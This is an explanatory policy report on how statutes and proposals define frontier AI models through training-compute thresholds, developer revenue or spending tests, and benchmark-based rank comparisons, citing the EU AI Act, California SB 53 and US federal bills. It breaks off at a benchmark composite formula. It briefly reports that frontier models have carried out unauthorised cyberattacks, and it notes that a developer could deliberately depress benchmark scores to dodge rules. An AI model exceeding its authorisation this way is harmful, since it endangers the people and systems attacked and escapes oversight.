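# Deciding which AI models count as frontier-class: thresholds, benchmarks and hidden tests

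## Why the law needs a category of frontier models

In AI policy, a frontier model is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and summarising a contract. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, three US states and the European Union have statutes for frontier models. Each statute places duties on only some developers, so it needs a rule for deciding which models or companies it covers.

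The set of frontier models changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gave eight examples as of March 2025. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven in May 2026. No model appears on both lists, although six developers do (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). A law that named the frontier models of March 2025 would have been out of date by May 2026.

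"Frontier-class model" is a general label for the models a rule of this kind covers, but the laws use their own terms. The EU's AI Act regulates the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", California the "frontier model", and US Executive Order 14409 the "covered frontier model". An earlier order, since rescinded, used "dual-use foundation model". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that these terms are not synonyms, though they all respond to the same problem. Researchers also disagree about what "frontier" means. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds that some define it by comparison with today's best models, others add the condition that the model could have dangerous capabilities, and a third group dismisses the term as hype.

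### Severe risks and costly duties

Legislators who single out frontier models believe that these models pose the gravest risks. California's lawmakers said so in the opening findings of their frontier AI statute, SB 53. The text, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) has since reported that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. It also quotes Nat Purser, an advocate of mandatory audits, who says that oversight gets harder as models become more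 powerful.

A further reason, which concerns ignorance more than danger, is that developers cannot fully predict what a model more advanced than its predecessors will be able to do, and may not know even after they have built it. *Legal Considerations* compares this with the US Toxic Substances Control Act, under which a manufacturer needs a licence for any chemical that is not on the regulator's list of known substances. On that reasoning, a model would leave the category once regulators understood it well enough. The two reasons can therefore lead to different results for the same model, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models have overtaken it, even though it may be well understood by then.

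The category also rests on a judgement about where severe risk lies now, and that risk is far from certain to stay at the frontier. The California legislature acknowledged in the same findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

The other reason for a separate category is cost, because a small company could hardly bear all the duties in force or under discussion. These include published safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, annual independent audits, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026). Bills before the US Congress go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and another that would require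 official approval before a developer could release an advanced model. In July 2026 Representative Scott Franklin defended a narrower federal bill by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Legislators also negotiate how heavy the duties are together with how broad the category is. While SB 53 was before the California legislature, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits and raised the annual revenue at which the strictest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists both changes among those that addressed opponents' concerns.

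### How developers train and test a model

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, often many billions of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the process that sets these weights.

The developer first pre-trains the model on an enormous body of text, fed to it in small fragments. At each step the model predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over a long run the model acquires grammar, many facts and some skill at programming, since all of these help to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing software that has to pass a series of checks. A scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights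 to make similar attempts more likely.

Both stages use arithmetic operations, and the total is the training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For years, more pre-training fairly reliably produced a more capable model, and several laws rely on that relationship. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the relationship may not last, because "reasoning" systems have improved by other routes, and that a law based on the scale of pre-training could lose its effect just as the risks from those routes grow.

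Nobody writes down what a model can do at any stage of its development, and inspecting the finished model's weights does not yet produce a reliable list of its abilities. To find out whether it can break into a hospital network, for example, someone has to give it tasks and see how it performs.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A simple benchmark for cyber capability might use 200 programs with known security flaws and score a model by the share of flaws it finds. The result is informative only if the test data differ from the training data. A model that saw the same programs during training, with the flaws marked, may score well by reproducing the answers, even if it can't find flaws in new programs. The 200 programs matter to the regulator only as a sample of the millions outside the test.

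A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during a test. On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text. The harness supplies the instructions, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, stores notes between steps and ends the attempt when the allotted time or money runs out. If the tester removes the tool for running code, the same model will probably find fewer flaws. Outside testing, "harness" has a broader sense, and Sexton notes its use for commercial platforms such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Code, through which a model can operate a computer.

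### Proxies and their errors

Legislators care about whether a model can cause serious harm and, ultimately, how likely that harm is. Testing measures the capability imperfectly. The likelihood depends on much besides the model, so two equally capable models can carry different risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tested them. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies these laws regulate, but the point does not depend on who makes it.

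Every rule therefore relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the rule is about. Usually the rule sets a threshold for that proxy. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Other fields also use thresholds. US law treats a bank with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important, and limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million.

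Proxies for AI risk vary in how directly they measure it. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, considers capability a better proxy for risk than training compute. It considers capability a less direct measure than an estimate of the risk itself, but easier to obtain. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on nested proxies easily stop serving their purpose.

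A rule is over-inclusive when it covers models or developers that pose little of the risk in question, and under-inclusive when it leaves out some that pose a good deal of it. A law that applied to every AI developer above a certain number of employees could be both. It might cover a huge company in another industry that was only exploring the use of AI, and leave out DeepSeek, a Chinese company that Bommasani and colleagues cite as proof that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model.

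Any threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, because risk varies by degrees and a threshold divides models into two groups. Raising the threshold covers fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors together, the legislature has to find a better quantity to measure or combine several. Joining criteria with "or" widens the category, as in "above this much compute, or as capable as models above it", while joining them with "and" narrows it, as in "above this much compute, and above this cost". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, changed from the "or" wording to the "and" wording as it passed through the legislature.

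A category that covers too many models hurts the public as well as developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that a compute threshold may miss smaller models with harmful capabilities while swamping evaluators with large, benign ones. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so time spent on harmless models leaves less for dangerous ones.

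### Four criteria for a good rule

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers start from a regulation's purpose, then consider how early they can determine the relevant quantity, how easily they can measure it and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to weigh similar points each year when it recommends changes to the statute's definitions. Together with the legal literature on certainty and evasion, these considerations suggest four criteria: a rule should track the risk, classify a model before its release, be hard to manipulate, and be predictable for those it binds.

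To track the risk, a rule has to select the dangerous models when it takes effect and keep selecting them as the technology changes. US export controls on supercomputers failed to do this. In the 1990s they defined a supercomputer by how many theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* judges that the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

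A duty to test a model before release is useless if the developer learns only after release that the duty applied. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but gets test results only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A rule that classifies a model after training but before release can still support a duty to test, though it comes too late for duties about the training itself, such as how the developer selects the data.

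A rule must resist manipulation because a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* raises the concern that a compute threshold may encourage developers to design models that fall below it. Developers have the same incentive with any quantity they can change without changing how dangerous the model is. Outside verification helps, and without it a law can fail entirely. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI policy as evidence that many companies may conclude a law does not cover them if they are left to decide for themselves.

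Predictability protects both developers and the public. A company that cannot tell whether a law applies to it may spend money on needless compliance, or may break the law unintentionally and be penalized. According to *Legal Considerations*, this uncertainty also harms the public through weaker compliance, more litigation and higher enforcement costs. The need for predictability gives crude measures some appeal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) prefers a definition based on performance, but acknowledges that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and can be more predictable for the companies concerned.

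The criteria conflict. Quantities that a developer knows early tend to be only indirectly related to the harm, and a rule with hidden details is hard to game but also hard to plan for. Four positions dominate the debate. Supporters of a compute threshold would cover any model whose training took more than a stated number of operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers, regardless of the properties of particular models. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the frontier by rank and includes general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best across a broad range of benchmarks. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government tests a model's cyber capability and compares the result with a classified threshold.

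## Counting training compute or the size of the developer

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look. They would generally decide which safeguards a model needs only after testing the model itself.

### Why count operations

The argument rests on scaling laws, equations that describe a pattern researchers have observed in many models. A model's loss, which measures the error in its predictions, falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters (another word for weights). Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models then pose greater risks, because criminals can do more with them and more people come to depend on them.

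A model's abilities can also improve suddenly as training compute grows. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Early versions could hardly add or multiply, but performance jumped at about 2×10²² training operations. Some researchers think that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article replies that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, since a nearly correct answer to a sum is still wrong. Such jumps give regulators a reason to examine the largest models before anyone has shown them to be dangerous.

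A developer also knows a model's training compute early, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and the company has to plan the number of operations before it starts. A law can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the weights from theft while they are still changing. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists criteria for a good definition, including whether a developer can tell before training begins that the statute will apply.

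Compute is also hard to manipulate. With a given design and training method, using fewer operations produces a weaker model, so a developer can escape the rule only by giving up some of the ability it is meant to cover. With a benchmark, a developer might deliberately lower the score and keep the ability. Outsiders can also check the compute figure. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how much computing a customer has used, without seeing the customer's data or design.

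Finally, operations cost money, so a high threshold spares small organisations. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. The full cost of building such a model is higher, because their estimate leaves out staff and earlier experiments and assumes a rental price per chip that they call rather optimistic.

Even Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", because it only roughly predicts loss, which is itself an imperfect guide to a model's abilities and the harm it could do. They therefore want to use compute only as a first filter. They compare it with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which start by asking whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and go into detail only if it does. If a harmless model exceeds the compute threshold, its developer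 only has to do some extra paperwork and testing. The comparison is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which may get no official scrutiny at all.

### How to work out the figure

For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small fragment of text that the model reads. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

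Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters (2×10¹¹) and trains on 15 trillion tokens (1.5×10¹³). Its estimated training compute is 6 × 2×10¹¹ × 1.5×10¹³, or 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and less than a fifth of California's threshold of 10²⁶. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only that fraction counts in the formula.

An inspector could check the result against hardware records. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9×10²⁰ operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that speed, training the example model would take about 9,500 of these chips ten weeks. In practice it would take more chips, because chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data.

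The formula covers pre-training, and there is no agreement on what else to include. A recital of the EU's AI Act (part of the introductory text that guides its interpretation) also counts fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the computing used to produce artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, and would have to recalculate the total each time.

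The second of these arguments has become weaker. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that the stages after pre-training took 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute and expected the share to rise. With a share that large, the choice of counting method can decide whether a law applies. A model with 9×10²⁵ operations of pre-training stays below a 10²⁶ threshold if later stages make up 5 per cent of its total compute, but exceeds it if they make up 20 per cent.

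Ball and Ramakrishnan list further difficulties with counting training compute. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the repeated work. An experimental technique may use a lot of compute and improve nothing. If models eventually keep learning while people use them, their training never ends. Two states could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether the same model counts as frontier-class, and a company near the threshold would have an incentive to pick the method that gives the lowest count.

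Heim and Koessler reply that the details of counting hardly matter while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. A company that stays below the threshold through clever accounting will probably cross it with its next model. This argument is persuasive for companies racing to build the largest models, but much less so for a company content to stay just below the threshold.

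### Where the laws draw the line

Most of the rules use one of two figures.

| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Test of the developer's size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a presumption | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Follows California | Follows California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
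| Illinois SB 315 | Follows California | $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | $50 million in annual revenue to be covered at all, more duties above $500 million | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10²⁶ | More duties at two higher levels of revenue and AI spending | In committee, under revision |

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can change the threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

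The American figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, now rescinded. It was ten times higher than the EU's because the order concerned models that did not yet exist, while the EU was regulating the best models of the time. In July 2024, by Heim and Koessler's count, one model on the EU market (Inflection-2) had officially crossed 10²⁵, and outside estimates put several others above it, including GPT-4. No developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶. The order also set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler are unsure about such thresholds because researchers know little about how scale affects specialised biological models.

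California's SB 53 uses both training compute and company size. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary, a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

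Other states have copied this design. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as functionally the same as the California and New York laws, except that it also requires outside audits. The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 in May. Jeremy Kudon, who directs a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected that audits are expensive for firms with few or no lawyers. But the bill applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and few startups earn that much. His objection is stronger as a warning that future amendments might extend the requirements to smaller firms.

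The main federal proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. A company would have counted as a frontier developer only if it had both trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and earned more than $50 million in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would have had no duties as a frontier developer, however powerful its model. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

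In July the two sponsors introduced a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), that goes further on frontier models. It classes every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and requires it to publish a report on each new model it releases. A "large" frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. For a "very large" developer the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and it must also hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

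The version of the bill on Rep. Lori Trahan's website mistakenly gives the threshold as "10✖26", which is 260 operations. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure, 10²⁶.

According to the same summary, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, and its targets are the California, New York and Illinois statutes. A federal definition would then matter far more than any state's, because models outside it could lose state oversight too. That part of the bill may not survive. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, so that it overrides only state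 laws less strict than the bill. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Under a Senate bill summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would test every system above 10²⁶ operations, and developers who refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Mark Warner and two other Democratic senators have introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. In a proposal that does not count operations, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to ban "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*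 (2026). A developer could not know before training whether its model would meet that description.

### When the same ability needs less compute

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer training operations. If the number required falls threefold a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take only 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1×10²⁵, in two years. That would put it far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

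*The role of compute thresholds* cites a slower rate of algorithmic progress, equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, the equivalent model needs about 1.6×10²⁵ operations after two years, and the requirement falls to the EU's threshold after two and a half. The two rates give dates only a few months apart.

Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of AI computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this would cut the cost of their $70 million training run to about $4 million in two years. Far more organisations can raise $4 million than $70 million, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover any that trained the model at that cost.

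Meanwhile, the largest developers keep using more compute. An analysis reported by JD Supra projects that, if trends continue, around 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 will by the start of 2030. Many of them will be well behind the best models of their day. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it will cover all of these models and more. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary models but misses models trained with less compute that can do what the most dangerous models could do a few years earlier.

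Heim and Koessler accept that the compute threshold will have to change, but they show that it is not obvious whether to lower or raise it. Lowering it as algorithms improve would keep it tied to the same level of ability, but it would also bring in startups and universities, leaving regulators with many more developers to supervise. Raising it would keep the number of developers manageable but miss some capable models. The right choice depends partly on whether society has learned to cope with models of that ability, for instance by fixing the software flaws they can find.

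They also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would keep the rule aimed at the frontier without new legislation. But if the largest run grows fourfold a year, a record-breaking model drops out of the category after about 20 months. A moving threshold therefore suits a law concerned with poorly understood models better than one concerned with dangerous abilities, which the older model still has.

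The FRONTIER Act would require a new Commerce Department official to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. The official could only raise the thresholds, so lowering them would take an act of Congress, even though efficiency gains are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. This would give the agency less power than it would have under a common arrangement described in *Legal Considerations*, in which Congress sets a general definition and an agency keeps a more technical one up to date.

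### Copying a larger model, and thinking for longer

Distillation is a quicker route to a capable small model than algorithmic progress, which is gradual and affects all developers. A developer has a large model, the teacher, answer many questions or write out solutions to problems, then trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate these outputs. The student acquires much of the teacher's skill in the chosen areas without repeating the search that produced it.

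A compute threshold misses a distilled model because training it takes too little compute. Suppose a student model with 20 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, a trillion of them written by a teacher model with 200 billion parameters. Training the student takes about 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the teacher's text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 4×10²³ FLOP. Even if the law counts the synthetic data, as the EU's recital suggests, the total is 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU's threshold. To cover the student, a law would have to count some of the teacher's own training compute as well, or name distilled models explicitly.

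A supporter of compute thresholds can answer that every student model learns from a teacher model. If the teacher was above the threshold, its developer has already had to test it, and the regulator has some warning of what a student might learn. The developer can also limit who may collect the teacher's outputs in bulk. These safeguards help less when the teacher's weights are public or when someone in another country does the copying.

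Compute used after training can also make a model more capable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The longer o1 reasoned, the better it did on many tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly used too little training compute for California's vetoed SB 1047 to have covered it. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Other leading developers soon adopted the method. Someone can also run hundreds of small models side by side, each on one part of a task, even if none of them comes near the threshold.

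Heim and Koessler wrote before o1 appeared, but they considered this general kind of improvement. They cited estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and suggested that regulators allow a margin of about a factor of ten when setting the threshold. They doubted that such techniques would let a small model overtake models with a hundred or a thousand times the pre-training compute, and noted that some of the techniques work better on larger models.

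The small reasoning models are evidence against this reply, at least in coding and mathematics, and coding matters a great deal for cyberattacks. The reply is still partly right, though. If large models gain as much from longer reasoning as small ones do, the most capable systems will still tend to be ones trained with a lot of compute, so a compute threshold can still identify them. But we can no longer assume that a model below the threshold is harmless.

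### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should stop trying to sort models. A statute could instead cover any company that spends heavily on advanced AI and regulate its conduct as a whole. Frontier companies change much more slowly than their products, and the United States has only five to ten of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and a legislature could count spending on computing alone.

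Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial regulation as their model. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a failure elsewhere in a bank can make its products dangerous overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks. A company might let a rival state steal a valuable training method, fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems, or use a model internally that it never releases. These risks come from how the company behaves, so a rule about the properties of its models can easily miss them.

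The approach also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. If a duty begins with each new model, the law must define how large a change makes a model new, and a poorly drawn definition will produce either constant paperwork or large gaps. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new ability in its systems, and report important decisions in between.

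Spending is hard to hide from an auditor, but a company might try to divide it among subsidiaries so that none reached the limit. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such splitting to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. SB 53 and both federal texts count affiliates together to prevent it.

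The effect of a company-size test depends heavily on what it measures. California's test measures revenue, so a laboratory funded by investors can spend billions and still avoid the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act adds spending but keeps a revenue condition, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion over three years and earned almost nothing would remain in the lowest tier. The Act's $1 billion spending threshold is also spread over 36 months, an average of about $333 million a year, which is much lower than the threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording.

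None of these laws adopts the proposal in full. Under each, a company's size matters only once it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this mixture a sensible intermediate step. It lets the law deal with a company's security and management, but it keeps the weaknesses of the compute threshold. A developer whose models all stay below the threshold has no duties, even if it spends enormous sums.

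A pure spending rule has the opposite gap. On Heim and Koessler's figures, $1 billion would pay for the computing in about 14 training runs of 10²⁶ operations. A company could therefore build a model above California's threshold while spending far less than the limit, even counting staff and failed experiments. DeepSeek has already shown how much a comparatively small organisation can achieve. The gap also widens over time, because falling prices and computing needs undermine a fixed spending limit just as they undermine a compute threshold. A lower limit would help for a while, but it would cover the smaller companies that the proposal is meant to spare.

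Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They write that a second set of company rules could work as long as only a manageable number of firms were building such models. With more firms than that, strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without cooperation between governments. They most confidently support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining developers.

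## Comparing a model with the best existing ones

A spending threshold can miss a small company that builds an excellent model cheaply, and a compute threshold can miss a model that needed unusually little training. A rule based on rank would cover both, because it depends only on how well a model performs compared with the best existing ones. Sexton wants legal definitions to change with the technology and, ideally, to be based on capability. However, his memo lists seven frontier models without giving the test a regulator would need to decide whether another model qualifies.

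### How close to the best is close enough

On its *Our mission* page, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". A new model can therefore qualify even if it doesn't outperform models that have been widely deployed for less than a year.

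The Frontier Model Forum wrote this definition to decide which companies can join. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), members must show that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale. The Forum made the category wider than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work.

An association can settle doubtful cases by discussion, but a law that carries fines would have to be more specific about which benchmarks count, how to combine them and how many users make a deployment wide. The definition of wide deployment already matters. Sexton reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting their latest models to selected companies and organisations, to give them time to fix security flaws. A model that never goes beyond such a group may never count as widely deployed, however good it is,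 and later models would then not have to beat it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses a similar definition that covers general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general benchmarks. According to the paper, the main difference from the Forum's definition is the word "systems". A system is a model plus the software around it, so a company that adds better tools to someone else's model may have a frontier system.

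The state of the art could include an unreleased model, whereas the Forum compares new models only with widely deployed ones. A model that exactly equals last year's best would meet the "no more than a year behind" wording but not the Forum's, which requires it to "outperform" that model.

*Legal Considerations* describes how the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have compared new models with a fixed standard. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model whose training compute made it likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. Because the standard would have stayed at the 2024 level, the law would have covered more models every year. It would also have been awkward to apply. The most capable models of the time had used 5×10²⁵ operations or fewer, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that nobody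 had yet built. Legislators later replaced this clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

### The European Union's test

The EU's test for whether a general-purpose AI model belongs to the systemic-risk class is relative to the most advanced models. According to *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's website for the Act, a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...", a phrase that also appears in the Service Desk's *Recital 111*. Benchmarks are among the tools for deciding whether a model has such capabilities. Passing the compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations only creates a presumption that it does.

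The Act's definition doesn't specify which models count as "the most advanced", either by number or by a time lag like the Forum's twelve months. If the phrase means the top three, a model has to match the third-best, but if it means the top twenty, it only has to match the twentieth.

The Commission can also designate a model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models already in the class. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision:

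- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or indications of it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, taking into account how easily the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
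- the number of registered end users.

Only the fifth criterion measures ability directly. The last two concern how widely people use the model, so the Commission could designate a popular model that is less capable than the best ones. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Commission on how to measure a model's reach. The annex does not rank or weight the criteria, which lets the Commission handle unusual cases but makes its decisions hard to predict.

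A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the developer has to show that the model, exceptionally and "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks. If its arguments do not persuade the Commission, the classification stands.

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, by Maldonado, describes the rebuttal differently, as a chance to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Suppose a company has used 3×10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre model. Benchmark results well below the leaders' would be enough on Maldonado's account, but under the wording of Article 52 they help only if they also show that the model presents no systemic risk. Maldonado's version would let the EU's class keep up with the technology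 even if the compute threshold never changed, because companies could make this argument more easily each year as the leading models improved.

If a model was designated individually, its developer must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reassess whether it belongs in the class, and must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date.

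### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Models rarely rank in the same order on every benchmark. One may lead in programming and trail in biology, so a rule based on rank has to specify how to combine the results.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, asked 15 outside experts to study how to apply these parts of the Act. AI Watch (2025), another Commission website, lists the six resulting reports. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), suggests a way to measure whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The report gives the experts' opinion, which the Commission has not adopted.

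They started with the scores of 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They first put the four sets of scores on a common scale, so that a benchmark with widely spread results would not dominate. Then they applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this sum works as a rough measure of general ability. Let P, Q, M and H be a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula is then:

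composite score = 2.60P + 3.27Q + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

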